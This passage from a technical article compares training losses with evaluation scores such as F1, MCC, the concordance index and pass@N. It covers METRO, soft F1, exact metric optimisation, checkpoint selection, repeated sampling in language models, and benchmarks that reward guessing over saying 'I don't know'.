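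Rare positives make the search more sensitive to small errors. By the same algebra, a model whose cost per case is ε above the minimum can have an F1 up to 2ε/b below the best possible, where b is the base rate. At a base rate of 1%, that is 200ε.

A more serious difficulty is that the equivalence holds for counted errors, while training minimises a smooth loss. The best F1 in the payment example is 10/19, so the theory gives a weight of 2.8 on frauds. With that weight, the size question has a weighted error count of 2.8 × 5 + 4 = 18, compared with 40 for the online question. But cross-entropy with the same weight is 0.500 for the size question and 0.461 for the online question, so training would still select the wrong one. With a weight of 1/3, training does narrowly select the size question, but the model then outputs 0.29 and 0.02, so it needs a threshold between these values to reach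 its F1 of 0.53.

Puthiya Parambath and colleagues acknowledge that the right weight in the loss need not match the true cost, so they include weights below 1 in their search and tune a threshold for every model. They compared these steps for logistic regression on four real datasets. Each dataset has several labels, with one classifier per label, and the table gives F1 averaged over the labels.

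| Dataset | Labels | No tuning | Tuned threshold | Tuned weight | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCV1 (news stories) | 101 | 40.9% | 52.9% | 48.5% | 53.3% |
| Siam (aviation safety reports) | 22 | 44.7% | 51.9% | 51.7% | 52.2% |
| Scene (photographs) | 6 | 67.0% | 69.9% | 69.8% | 70.1% |
| Yeast (genes) | 14 | 38.8% | 47.4% | 47.4% | 47.2% |

A tuned threshold alone raised F1 by 3 to 12 points. Adding the search over weights changed it by half a point at most. Switching to a support vector machine with both steps gained about another point on the two text datasets and nothing on the other two. A tuned threshold can fall far short, as it does on Galaxy, but on ordinary data it seems to achieve most of what a linear model can.

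### METRO

Mao and colleagues extended the idea to every score that is a ratio of two weighted sums of TP, FP, FN and TN. Their method, METRO, replaces the ratio with a difference. If N is the numerator and D the denominator, and D is positive, then N/D ≥ f means the same as N − fD ≥ 0. The highest value of N − fD that any model in the set can reach is positive when f is below the best ratio, zero when f equals it, and negative when f is above it. (The paper writes the score as a loss, so its multiplier λ corresponds to −f here.)

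This suggests a binary search. The developer guesses f, trains a model to maximise N − fD, then raises the guess if the result is positive and lowers it if negative. With finite data, the sign is uncertain when the result is close to zero, and the theoretical margin of error may be too wide to be useful. Mao and colleagues instead trained one model for each value of λ on a grid in their experiments and chose among them by cross-validation.

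For F1, the difference is just the cost condition from the previous derivation, multiplied by 2. What METRO changes is the smooth loss. It puts a price on all four outcomes, including correct ones, and adds a constant so that no price is negative. With the logistic loss and the constant that Mao and colleagues suggest, the loss for a target f of at least 0.5 is:

Loss on a positive = −(1 + f) ln p − (2f − 1) ln(1 − p)

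Loss on a negative = −(1 + f) ln(1 − p) − ln p

The loss on each case now pushes the output p both up and down. With f = 0.9, it is lowest at p = 0.70 for a positive and p = 0.34 for a negative, so even a model that could separate the classes perfectly would not minimize the loss by outputting 0 or 1. For a group of cases with true probability q, the best output is above 0.5 exactly when q is above f/2, the correct F1 threshold.

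METRO's loss leads to the right choice in the payment example. With f = 10/19, the loss averages 1.646 for the size question and 1.656 for the online question. Ruling out 50 payments with certainty now lowers the loss only slightly, because the best output for a payment that is certain to be negative is 0.40.

Mao and colleagues tested METRO on two classes from each of three image datasets, using a small convolutional network trained for 100 epochs. The table shows the average F1 over five runs.

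| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0.900 | 0.927 | 0.968 |
| Tuned threshold | 0.904 | 0.932 | 0.968 |
| Tuned weight | 0.909 | 0.932 | 0.968 |
| Tuned weight and threshold | 0.919 | 0.934 | 0.968 |
| METRO | 0.936 | 0.941 | 0.971 |

METRO came first on all three. Its lead is clear on CIFAR-10, where its standard deviation was 0.004. On CIFAR-100, its lead over a tuned weight and threshold is smaller than either method's standard deviation of about 0.01.

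These results are limited evidence about rare positives. The two CIFAR tasks are balanced, and with an F1 near 0.9 the best threshold for calibrated probabilities is about 0.45, so close to the default of 0.5 that tuning had almost nothing to correct. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that METRO still needs testing on more imbalanced data.

It is also unclear why METRO did better. Its guarantee includes the gap between the lowest loss in the set and the loss the model could reach by choosing its output separately for every input. In the payment example, this gap is 0.250 − 0.214 = 0.036 for cross-entropy. Mao and colleagues note that the gap is often close to zero for complex neural networks, which can nearly separate their training data. If it was also small in these experiments, the limits of the model were probably not the main problem. METRO's softened targets resemble label smoothing, a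 common way to reduce overfitting, so reduced overfitting may account for some of the gain. Comparing METRO with label smoothing plus a tuned threshold would help settle the question.

### Soft versions of F1 and MCC

A more direct approach is to make the score itself smooth. Tsoi and colleagues replace each yes-or-no label with a degree s between 0 and 1. A positive case with s = 0.8 counts as 0.8 of a true positive and 0.2 of a false negative. With y again standing for the true class, F1 becomes:

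Soft F1 = 2 Σ ys / Σ (y + s)

Training then minimises 1 minus this value. The simplest choice is to let s be the predicted probability p. Model A from the earlier example gave 0.8 to 6 positives and 4 negatives, and 0.2 to 4 positives and 86 negatives. Its soft F1 is:

Σ ys = 6 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.2 = 5.6

Σ (y + s) = 10 + 10 × 0.8 + 90 × 0.2 = 36

Soft F1 = 11.2/36 = 0.31

Its real F1 is 0.60. The soft F1 is lower mainly because each of the 86 easy negatives counts as a fifth of a false positive. Putting the same soft counts into the MCC formula gives 0.23 instead of 0.56.

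Unlike real F1, soft F1 has a useful slope. Writing D for the denominator, the slope with respect to the degree s of one case is:

(2/D) × (y − soft F1/2)

Raising s slightly therefore increases soft F1 at a rate of (2/D)(1 − F/2) for a positive and decreases it at a rate of (2/D)(F/2) for a negative, where F is the current soft F1. The factors 1 − F/2 and F/2 are the same weights used in the search over class weights. Training on soft F1 works like weighted training in which the weights change with the model's current soft F1, so a single run replaces the search.

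Several published losses, including sigmoidF1 and AnyLoss, use a steep sigmoid to turn p into s, so that s is closer to a real label. Li, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Multiclass Neural Network Classifier Criterion with Task Performance Metrics*, extended soft counts to many classes and to MCC. They gradually make the conversion steeper during training, and they prove that the soft score approaches the real one. They also prove that the best weights for the soft score approach the best weights for the real score, if the two highest class probabilities never get too close. However, gradient descent may not find these best weights.

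### What soft scores cost

Steepness creates a trade-off between accuracy and slope. The table shows model A's soft F1 for several conversions. All but the first are centred on a threshold of 0.5. The last column gives the slope of s at p = 0.2, which is the model's output for the four positives it misses.

| Conversion from p to s | Soft F1 (real F1 is 0.60) | Slope at p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| s = p | 0.31 | 1 |
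| Sigmoid, steepness 10 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Sigmoid, steepness 20 | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| Sigmoid, steepness 50 | 0.60 | 0.00002 |

At a steepness of 50, soft F1 is almost exact, but its gradient is almost zero away from the threshold. Tsoi and colleagues replace the sigmoid with a line that bends twice, which keeps some slope everywhere. Even so, the gradient with respect to the logit is still multiplied by p(1 − p). For a positive at p = 0.01, that factor is 0.0099, while the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the logit is −0.99. Training on a soft score therefore does little to correct the positives that the model gets most wrong. This could be a particular problem early in training, when the output for nearly every case is low.

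The outputs also stop being probabilities. For a group of cases with true probability q, the average slope is proportional to q − F/2 whatever the current output, so training pushes s towards 1 when q is above F/2 and towards 0 when q is below it. In the earlier example, 20 cases have a true probability of 0.4 and 80 have 0.025. Reporting those probabilities gives a soft F1 of 0.33, while outputs of 1 and 0 give 0.53. The second model makes the best decisions for F1, but a user who reads its output of 1 as certainty will be wrong about 12 of the 20 cases. Recalibration could restore the 0.4, but if training had pushed cases at 0.4 and cases at 0.9 both to 1, it could not separate them again. The developer could then no longer adapt the model when the base rate or the relative importance of the two kinds of error changes.

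Small batches cause a third problem, because F1 is not an average over cases. Suppose batches of 10 are drawn at random from a large population with the proportions of the first confusion matrix, whose F1 was 0.55. F1 is then 0/0 in 17% of the batches and averages 0.43 in the rest, so training on them optimises a different quantity from the population's F1. Mao and colleagues object to optimising the ratio computed on a sample for a related reason, which is that the expected value of a ratio is not the ratio of the expected values.

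When positives are very rare, many batches provide no signal for training on soft F1. If a batch contains no positives, soft F1 and its slope are both 0 whatever the model outputs. In the TensorFlow fraud data, about 80% of random batches of 128 payments contain no fraud, as do about 17% of batches of 1,024. A model trained with cross-entropy can still learn from these batches that the payments are legitimate. Larger batches reduce the problem. Ensuring that every batch contains positives would also reduce it, but would change the base rate and therefore F1 itself.

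### Do soft scores beat a tuned threshold?

Tsoi and colleagues report higher F1 from training on soft F1 than from training on cross-entropy. On Adult, a set of census records with 24% positives, the same network reached an F1 of 0.63 with soft F1 and 0.26 with cross-entropy. On a smaller dataset about conversational groups, with 30% positives, the scores were 0.75 and 0.70.

But each figure is an average over nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, so the cross-entropy network was never scored at a tuned threshold. This averaging favours outputs near 0 and 1. In the example with true probabilities of 0.4 and 0.025, a model that outputs these probabilities has an F1 of 0.53 at the four lowest thresholds and 0 at the other five, for an average of 0.24. A model that outputs 1 and 0 for the same two groups has an F1 of 0.53 at all nine. With a tuned threshold, the two models make identical decisions.

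Puthiya Parambath and colleagues also used the Adult dataset and found little difference in performance between their linear methods. Logistic regression with a tuned weight had an F1 of 0.68. A much simpler model trained on weighted cross-entropy seems to do at least as well on Adult as the network trained on soft F1, although the comparison is rough because the two studies prepared the data separately and scored it differently. Tsoi and colleagues say that their method does not compete with threshold tuning and that developers could combine the two.

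### Optimising the exact score

Peng, Travadi and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Reformulation and Optimization for Direct Metric Optimization in Binary Imbalanced Classification*, avoid smoothing the labels. They give every training case an extra variable s between 0 and 1, compute F1 from these variables, and require each s to agree with the label that the model's output implies. With a threshold t, and [v]₊ meaning v if it is positive and 0 otherwise, the condition is:

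s + [s + p − 1 − t]₊ − [s + p − t]₊ = 0

Whenever p differs from t, only the correct label satisfies this equation. If p = 0.8 and t = 0.5, the left side is 0 at s = 1 and −0.3 at s = 0. Unlike a step function, the left side also has a nonzero slope when the equation does not hold. Suppose the optimiser sets s = 1 to count a positive case as found, but the model outputs only p = 0.42. The left side is then 1 − 0.92 = 0.08, which is how far p must rise to reach the threshold of 0.5.

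Training maximises F1 minus a penalty for broken conditions, and the penalty grows in each round until the conditions hold. Peng and colleagues relax the equations to inequalities and prove that this does not change the best solution. They also add a term that pushes the outputs towards 0 or 1, so these outputs, too, are not calibrated probabilities.

They tested it on four datasets, with ten runs each. For card fraud they trained a three-layer network. For the images and text they trained only a linear layer on features from a large pretrained network, so those models were limited in the way that can make a tuned threshold insufficient. The table gives average F1 on test data, except in the last column.

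| Dataset | Weighted cross-entropy, threshold 0.5 | Weighted cross-entropy, tuned threshold | Exact method, tuned threshold | Exact method, training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud | 0.295 | 0.772 | 0.768 | 1.000 |
| Retina photographs | 0.588 | 0.588 | 0.585 | 0.651 |
| Sentences about drug side effects | 0.790 | 0.797 | 0.823 | 0.851 |
| Bone X-rays | 0.526 | 0.483 | 0.570 | 0.578 |

The comparison is fairer than most because every method's threshold was tuned. On card fraud, tuning raised the F1 of weighted cross-entropy from 0.295 to 0.772, and the exact method then had no advantage. The retina results were also practically equal. On the drug sentences, the exact method led by 0.026, several times the standard deviations of 0.002 and 0.005. This is the best evidence here that optimising F1 can help a limited model.

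The X-ray result is harder to interpret because Peng and colleagues tuned the thresholds on the training data, which has a different class balance from the test data. Tuning therefore made weighted cross-entropy worse. Without tuning, the exact method had a smaller lead, 0.563 to 0.526. Peng and colleagues suggest tuning on separate validation data instead. They also left out unweighted cross-entropy with a tuned threshold, which is the simplest alternative and the one that the plug-in theorems support.

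SigmoidF1 was erratic in the same experiments. After tuning, it had the best F1 of all nine methods on the X-rays, at 0.663, and the worst on the retina photographs and drug sentences. Its F1 on the retina photographs was 0.415 in every run, to three decimal places. Labeling every photograph positive would give about the same F1 if 26% of them were positive, so training had probably become stuck at that rule.

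On card fraud data, the exact method reached a perfect F1 in training but only 0.768 on new payments. Better optimisation of the score cannot help much there, because the model already fits its few hundred frauds perfectly and needs more examples. The method is also hard to scale because it adds a variable and a condition for every training case and processes the whole dataset at each step. Processing the whole dataset avoids the small-batch problem, but Peng and colleagues say it makes the current version unsuitable for large datasets.

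## How the gap appears in trained models

After each training epoch, the developer can save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, and at the end keep the one that does best on validation data. Many developers choose the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, which they compute anyway. That checkpoint can have a lower F1 or MCC than another one they saved.

### Two ways to measure the gap

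The first measurement is the rank correlation between loss and score along a run. Rank the checkpoints from worst to best by validation loss, and again by validation score. If d is the difference between a checkpoint's two ranks and n is the number of checkpoints, Spearman's rank correlation is:

1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

It equals 1 when the two orders match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

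The second is selection regret, the score lost by choosing on loss. To get it, take the test score of the checkpoint with the best validation score and subtract the test score of the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. An invented run with five checkpoints shows both:

| Checkpoint | Validation loss | Validation F1 | Test F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
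| 3 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

The squared rank differences add up to 22, so the rank correlation is 1 − 132/120 = −0.10. Checkpoint 3 has the lowest loss and checkpoint 4 has the highest F1, so selecting by loss gives a regret of 0.04 in F1.

Regret is a safer guide than rank correlation, because rank correlation ignores the size of the changes. If all five F1 scores kept their order but were within 0.001 of each other, the correlation would still be −0.10, although the choice would hardly matter.

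### Evidence from survival prediction

*Value-Monotonicity Matters* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2026) used both measurements on deep survival prediction, in which a neural network estimates which patients will die or relapse sooner. The usual score is the concordance index, the share of comparable pairs of patients that the model puts in the right order. This index has no threshold, so the numbers below don't carry over directly to F1 or MCC.

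Chen and colleagues compared the standard losses in this field, which are likelihoods closely related to cross-entropy, with a loss that approximates the share of wrongly ordered pairs. They trained networks for 100 epochs on 18 datasets. Ten held clinical and genetic records, four held scans and four held tissue slides.

Over the second half of training, the rank correlation ranged from 0.03 to 0.50 across the groups of data for the widely used Cox likelihood, and from 0.96 to 0.99 for the new loss. The new loss was a much better guide to progress, but the resulting models ranked patients about equally well, with an average concordance of 0.781 and 0.785 on the clinical and genetic records.

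Selection regret for the new loss never exceeded 0.011. For the other losses, it was small on average but unpredictable. It exceeded 0.02 on one to eight of the 18 datasets, depending on the loss, and reached 0.11 in the worst case.

The gap arises because sharpening changes the likelihood but not the order of the patients. Chen and colleagues warn that once the order has settled, the concordance index changes mostly by chance, so a low or negative correlation between the loss and the index late in training shows that the loss has become uninformative, not that a lower loss predicts a worse index.

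### Choosing checkpoints for F1 and MCC

The closest evidence for F1 and MCC comes from *Don't stop me now* by Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026). They trained small networks on 26 tabular datasets for up to 20,000 epochs, and a 50-layer image network on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. They measured accuracy, MCC and macro-F1, which averages the F1 of every class so that rare classes count as much as common ones.

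For each run, they found the best test score at any epoch and calculated how far the chosen checkpoint fell below it, as a percentage of that best score. They used the validation data either to pick a checkpoint after a full training run or to stop training once the chosen measure had gone 20 epochs without improving, which is called early stopping. The table gives the 95th percentile of the drop for networks trained on cross-entropy, so 95% of runs lost no more than the figure shown.

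| Data and score | Full run, chosen by loss | Full run, chosen by score | Stopped and chosen by loss | Stopped and chosen by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular, accuracy | 12.5% | 10.4% | 17.1% | 19.8% |
| Tabular, macro-F1 | 31.2% | 17.1% | 33.5% | 43.4% |
| Tabular, MCC | 16.5% | 10.7% | 18.5% | 32.4% |
| Images, accuracy | 18.3% | 1.8% | 18.3% | 3.0% |
| Images, macro-F1 | 21.0% | 2.1% | 21.0% | 2.1% |
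| Images, MCC | 8.3% | 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.7% |

When training ran to the end, choosing by the score was better in every row, and by a wide margin on images. The MCC figures understate the drop because Apicella and colleagues rescaled MCC to run from 0 to 1. If the best MCC is 0.6, its rescaled value is 0.8, and a 16.5% drop leaves 0.668, which is an MCC of about 0.34.

With early stopping, the tabular results reverse, likely because F1 and MCC change in steps. A network can improve for 20 epochs without any validation case crossing the threshold, and the stopping rule counts a tie as no improvement. Rare positives make this worse. If a new network labels everything negative for its first 21 epochs, its F1 for the positive class stays at 0 and training stops, perhaps thousands of epochs too soon, even though cross-entropy would have kept falling.

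So the loss can be better for deciding when to stop training, and the score for deciding which checkpoint to keep. An obvious way to combine them is to stop on the loss, with plenty of patience, and then choose among the saved checkpoints by score. Apicella and colleagues leave such mixed rules for future work.

Another result suggests why selecting checkpoints by cross-entropy worked so badly on images. With the same cross-entropy training and full runs, selecting instead by C-Loss, which limits how much any single case can add, cut the 95th percentile of the macro-F1 shortfall from 21.0% to 1.4%. This fits the earlier finding by Mukhoti and colleagues that a few confident mistakes drive the late rise in validation loss. On the tabular data, however, selecting by C-Loss still gave a shortfall of 21.8%.

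The results support only limited conclusions about rare positives, because they aren't broken down by base rate and the networks always output the most probable class. Retuning the threshold at each checkpoint might have closed part of the gap. Even a good selection rule would show some loss, because it is compared with the best of up to 20,000 checkpoints, which scored highest partly by luck.

The consistency theorems for tuned thresholds don't contradict any of this. *Beyond Surrogates* (Pu, Lian and Chen, 2026) points out that consistency gives no rate at which the score must improve during training.

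### Finding the cause

Suppose a later checkpoint has a lower loss than an earlier one but a worse F1. The following steps help to find out why.

1. Divide the held-out data into a fitting part and a comparison part, with the same share of positives in each.
2. Plot the total loss on true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives over training. Plot the number of cases in each group too, because a case that crosses the threshold takes its loss with it.
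3. Recalibrate both checkpoints on the fitting part with Platt scaling, then compute their losses on the comparison part.
4. Retune both thresholds on the fitting part, then compute F1 or MCC on the comparison part.
5. Repeat steps 1, 3 and 4 with other random splits.

The third step is to compare the checkpoints by refinement error, as Berta and colleagues suggest. Recalibrating normally changes the loss without affecting the best F1. Retuning the threshold changes F1, but the loss stays the same. If the disagreement disappears after one of these steps, that step shows the cause.

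| Result | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The loss moved on correctly labelled cases and few labels changed | Sharpening | Ignore the change in loss if only labels matter |
| After recalibration, the checkpoint with the better F1 also has the lower loss | Calibration error | Recalibrate before comparing losses |
| After retuning, the checkpoint with the lower loss also has the better F1 | A poor threshold | Keep the new threshold |
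| The disagreement survives both steps | The checkpoints separate different kinds of case | Choose by tuned score, or try a more flexible model or another loss |
| The winner changes from split to split | Too few positives | Collect more positives or use cross-validation |

Pairs of models from earlier sections illustrate three of the rows. Loss and F1 ranked models A and C differently because of calibration, and ranked the models with true and overstated probabilities differently because of the threshold. Even after both steps, loss and F1 still give different rankings for model C and the model that ruled out half of the data.

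The case in the last row of the table will be common when positives are rare. With 50 positives in the comparison part and a recall of 0.6, the standard error of recall alone is √(0.6 × 0.4/50), or about 0.07. A difference of 0.02 in F1 between two checkpoints is then very weak evidence that one is better than the other.

### Language models and repeated attempts

A language model is a classifier with a very large number of classes. Given some text, it outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Pretraining minimises cross-entropy on a huge collection of text, and fine-tuning often uses the same loss on a narrower set of examples. Users and developers then judge the model by whether its answers are right.

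For problems with checkable answers, such as computer programs or formal proofs, a developer can sample many answers and keep one that passes the check. The score for this is pass@N, the chance that at least one of N answers is correct. If the model gives a right answer with probability p, then:

pass@N = 1 − (1 − p)^N

On a single problem, pass@N always rises with p. On a set of problems, it also depends on how the model's chance of success varies across them. Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, give an example with two problems. One model always gets the first right and the second wrong, so its pass@N is 50% for every N. Another gets each right with probability 0.1, so its pass@1 is only 10%, but its pass@7 is 52% and its pass@50 is 99%.

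This trade-off appeared in practice when Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model from 2024, was fine-tuned on 12,000 mathematics problems and tested on another 500. The model had to answer without writing out its reasoning.

| Passes through the training data | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 | pass@4,000 (about) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
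| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

More training improved the first attempt but made repeated attempts less useful. The model became more confident in its most likely answers, most of which were wrong, so repeated sampling kept producing the same mistakes. Most of the harm came from training on easy problems. Training on the easiest ones improved pass@256 earlier on, but made it worse near the end of the first pass through the data.

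No single set of probabilities is best for pass@N at every N. Suppose that, for some group of problems, the model has narrowed the answer to two candidates, and the first is right 70% of the time. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives the first candidate a probability of 0.7. For pass@1 the best probability is 1, because the second candidate is more likely to be wrong. For pass@10 it is about 0.52, so that the ten samples are likely to include both candidates. Chen and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the best confidence in the top answer, and both fall as N grows.

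Their remedy is to train on −ln(pass@N) for each example. The slope of this loss is the slope of cross-entropy times a factor:

N p (1 − p)^(N−1) / (1 − (1 − p)^N)

For N = 256, the factor is 0.88 at p = 0.001, 0.21 at p = 0.01 and nearly zero at p = 0.1. Like focal loss, it reduces the influence of examples the model already handles, but here the cut-off depends on how many attempts the model will get.

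The effect was much weaker when the model wrote out its reasoning, as current models usually do. Between the third and fifth passes, pass@64 under cross-entropy fell from 61.7% to 60.9%, a change about as large as the measurement error. The modified loss, using an approximation for N = 64, reached a pass@64 of 64.3%, but its pass@1 was 7.8%, compared with 9.9% under cross-entropy.

The experiment is also stronger evidence about training loss than about held-out loss. In the two-problem example, the overconfident model gives a right answer zero probability, so its cross-entropy is infinite. A developer who measured cross-entropy on held-out problems would have rejected that model too. The table shows that driving down the training loss can hurt pass@N, but a developer who watched the held-out loss might have stopped training before that happened.

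### When the held-out loss misleads as well

In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a case where even fresh data give no warning. They trained a small language model to find paths through graphs. In 90% of the graphs the correct path followed one rule, and in the other 10% it followed the opposite rule. The prompt contained enough information to tell the two kinds of graph apart, but doing so was too hard for the model.

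Every training step used new examples, so the model could not memorise them. The loss fell throughout training, but the chance of finding the right path in many attempts rose and then fell, because the model kept improving on the common graphs in ways that made it worse on the rare ones.

A simplified version gives the same pattern. Suppose the model knows both rules but can't tell which applies.

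| Probability given to the common and rare rules | Cross-entropy | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.325 | 82% | 96.5% |

The model in the second row has half the loss of the model in the first and does much better on single attempts, but its pass@10 on the rare graphs is 65%, down from 99.9%. It is perfectly calibrated, so recalibration would not reveal a problem. This resembles the case of a rare positive class, where an average over all cases can favor a model that does slightly worse on the rare ones in exchange for doing better on the rest.

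*The Coverage Principle* proposes the coverage profile as a better predictor of pass@N. The coverage profile at N is the share of answers in the data whose true probability is at least N times the probability the model gives them, so lower is better. Cross-entropy depends on the average logarithm of the ratio of true probability to model probability, while the coverage profile measures how often that ratio is very large. In the graph experiment, the two measures predicted success about equally well for small N, but the coverage profile did better for large N.

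The two measures are connected. If D is the amount by which the cross-entropy of a whole answer exceeds its lowest possible value, then for N above e (about 2.7):

coverage profile at N ≤ D / (ln N − 1)

With D = 0.1 and N = 100, at most 2.8% of answers can be badly covered, so a low enough loss does guarantee good coverage. But D adds up over tokens. An excess loss of 0.01 per token over 1,000 tokens gives D = 10, which puts the bound above 1, so it no longer limits the share of badly covered answers. Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that models trained on cross-entropy can reach good coverage sooner than this bound suggests, so a model can be better than its loss indicates.

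The true probabilities are usually unknown, so a developer can't compute the coverage profile directly. *The Coverage Principle* suggests a tournament between checkpoints. The developer compares each checkpoint with every other checkpoint and counts the held-out answers to which the other checkpoint gives at least N times as much probability. The developer then keeps the checkpoint whose largest count is smallest. In the graph experiment, this method selected a checkpoint with a better pass@N than the checkpoint with the lowest loss.

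### Why loss can still predict success across many models

Other research finds that pretraining loss predicts task performance well. *The Coverage Principle* cites several scaling studies that found this by comparing loss with task results across models of different sizes and amounts of training. They include *Compression represents intelligence linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), where better compression means lower cross-entropy on text, and *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2025). *The Coverage Principle* also cites work that reached the opposite conclusion, such as *Scaling laws are unreliable for downstream tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025).

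Part of the disagreement may come from the range of models that researchers compare. A model trained with far more data and computing power is likely to have both a much lower loss and much better answers. Two checkpoints from the same run may differ in loss by only a hundredth, so other influences on the score can easily matter more than that difference.

Suppose the score falls linearly as the loss rises, with some random scatter, and the two have a correlation of magnitude 0.95 across a wide range of models. Among models whose losses are spread a tenth as widely, with the same scatter, the magnitude shrinks to about 0.29. Loss can therefore be excellent for predicting what a much larger training run will achieve but poor for choosing among that run's last ten checkpoints.

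Whether the gap appears also depends on the kind of score. In both the mathematics and the graph experiments, success on the first attempt improved during training, while success over many attempts got worse. A scaling study that grades one answer per question could therefore find a steady relationship between loss and score in the same models. That relationship is also less reliable when training concentrates on a narrow task, because the model can then lower its loss by becoming more confident about a few common patterns.

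### When the score rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where the score itself is at fault, whereas the discussion so far has treated the score as the goal and the loss as an imperfect guide to it. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing gives a higher average score whenever the model has any chance of being right.

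Cross-entropy has the opposite effect. If a pretrained model gives a set of statements too much total probability, scaling that probability down lowers the loss, so training tends to remove the error. OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards the model for preferred answers.

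Suppose a well-calibrated model answers 100 questions. For 60 of them, it assigns its answer a 90% probability of being correct, and for the other 40, a 10% probability.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Usual score | Score with 1 point off per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 58 | 42 | 0 | 58 | 16 |
| Answer only when 90% sure | 54 | 6 | 40 | 54 | 48 |

The usual score ranks the policy that makes seven times as many errors above the other. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, though possibly less than it gave for an answer with invented details.

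They propose that each test state a confidence threshold t in its instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Answering with a probability p of being right then beats "I don't know" when:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t

p > t

Deducting 1 point for a wrong answer sets the threshold at 0.5, and deducting 9 points sets it at 0.9. The usual tests deduct nothing, so their threshold is 0. Recall's best threshold is also 0, because recall doesn't penalize false alarms either.

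Good calibration alone doesn't eliminate false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a calibrated pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because nothing else in the text would let it infer them. To avoid these errors, the model must learn when to decline to answer, but a test that never rewards declining gives developers little reason to train for it. The case for the proposed scoring rests on this incentive and the review of benchmarks, not on a training experiment, so how much it would reduce false statements is unknown.

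## What F1 and MCC leave out

A bank that screens card payments wants to lose less money to fraud without blocking too many honest customers. F1 and MCC are only proxies for that aim. Both trade missed fraud against false alarms at a rate that depends on the classifier and the base rate, and neither formula includes how much harm each kind of error does.

### The costs that F1 implies

If a missed positive is as bad as c false alarms, the best threshold is 1/(1 + c) for every classifier. Maximising F1 instead amounts to setting c = 2/F1 − 1, where F1 is the highest score the classifier can reach.

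| Best F1 | Threshold | False alarms that one missed positive is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 19 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.475 | 1.1 |

Suppose a hospital replaces a tumour detector whose best F1 is 0.2 with one whose best F1 is 0.8. If it sets the cut-off to maximise F1 both times, it treats a missed tumour as being as bad as 9 false alarms before the change and 1.5 afterwards, although tumours are no less dangerous. A patient with a calibrated probability of 0.3 under both models would get a follow-up scan with the old model but not with the new one. No fixed ratio justifies both decisions, because the scan is worthwhile only if a missed tumour is more than 2.33 times as bad as a false alarm. Lipton and colleagues contrast F1 with ordinary cost-sensitive decisions, where the cut-off depends only on the costs.

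MCC also implies a cost ratio that changes with the base rate. In Holzmann and Klar's bell-curve simulation, the thresholds that maximize MCC correspond to a cost ratio c of 1.3 at a base rate of 30% and 5 at a base rate of 1%.

Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, shows the problem from another angle by rewriting F1 in terms of errors. With A actual positives and L positive labels:

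1 − F1 = (FN + FP) / (A + L)

The numerator counts all errors equally. The denominator grows with the number of positive labels, right or wrong, so between two classifiers with equally many errors, F1 favours the one that labels more cases positive. Ferrer illustrates this with 1,000 cases, 100 of them positive:

| Missed positives | False alarms | Total errors | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 90 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
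| 45 | 45 | 90 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 90 | 0 | 90 | 0.18 | 0.30 |

If a missed positive is as bad as a false positive, these three classifiers are equally good. A developer may well prefer the first because missed positives are worse, but Ferrer argues that the developer should then state how much worse they are instead of relying on the denominator of F1 to weight the errors.

### One detector at four base rates

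Suppose a detector catches 90% of positives and wrongly flags 1% of negatives. If only the base rate changes, its scores are:

| Base rate | Precision | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 1% | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| 0.1% | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.27 |

The fall in F1 reflects a real problem, since at a base rate of 0.1% about 11 of every 12 alarms are false. But a poor detector on an easier population could also have an F1 of 0.15, and a reader can't tell the two cases apart from the score alone. Ferrer likens comparing F1 scores across datasets with different base rates to comparing one system's accuracy with another's balanced accuracy.

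The base rate in a dataset may also not reflect the rate in the real world. Holzmann and Klar point out that negatives are often cheap to collect and positives expensive, so researchers effectively choose the base rate. With 100 positives and 9,900 negatives, the detector above has an F1 of 0.62. With twice as many negatives, its F1 drops to 0.46.

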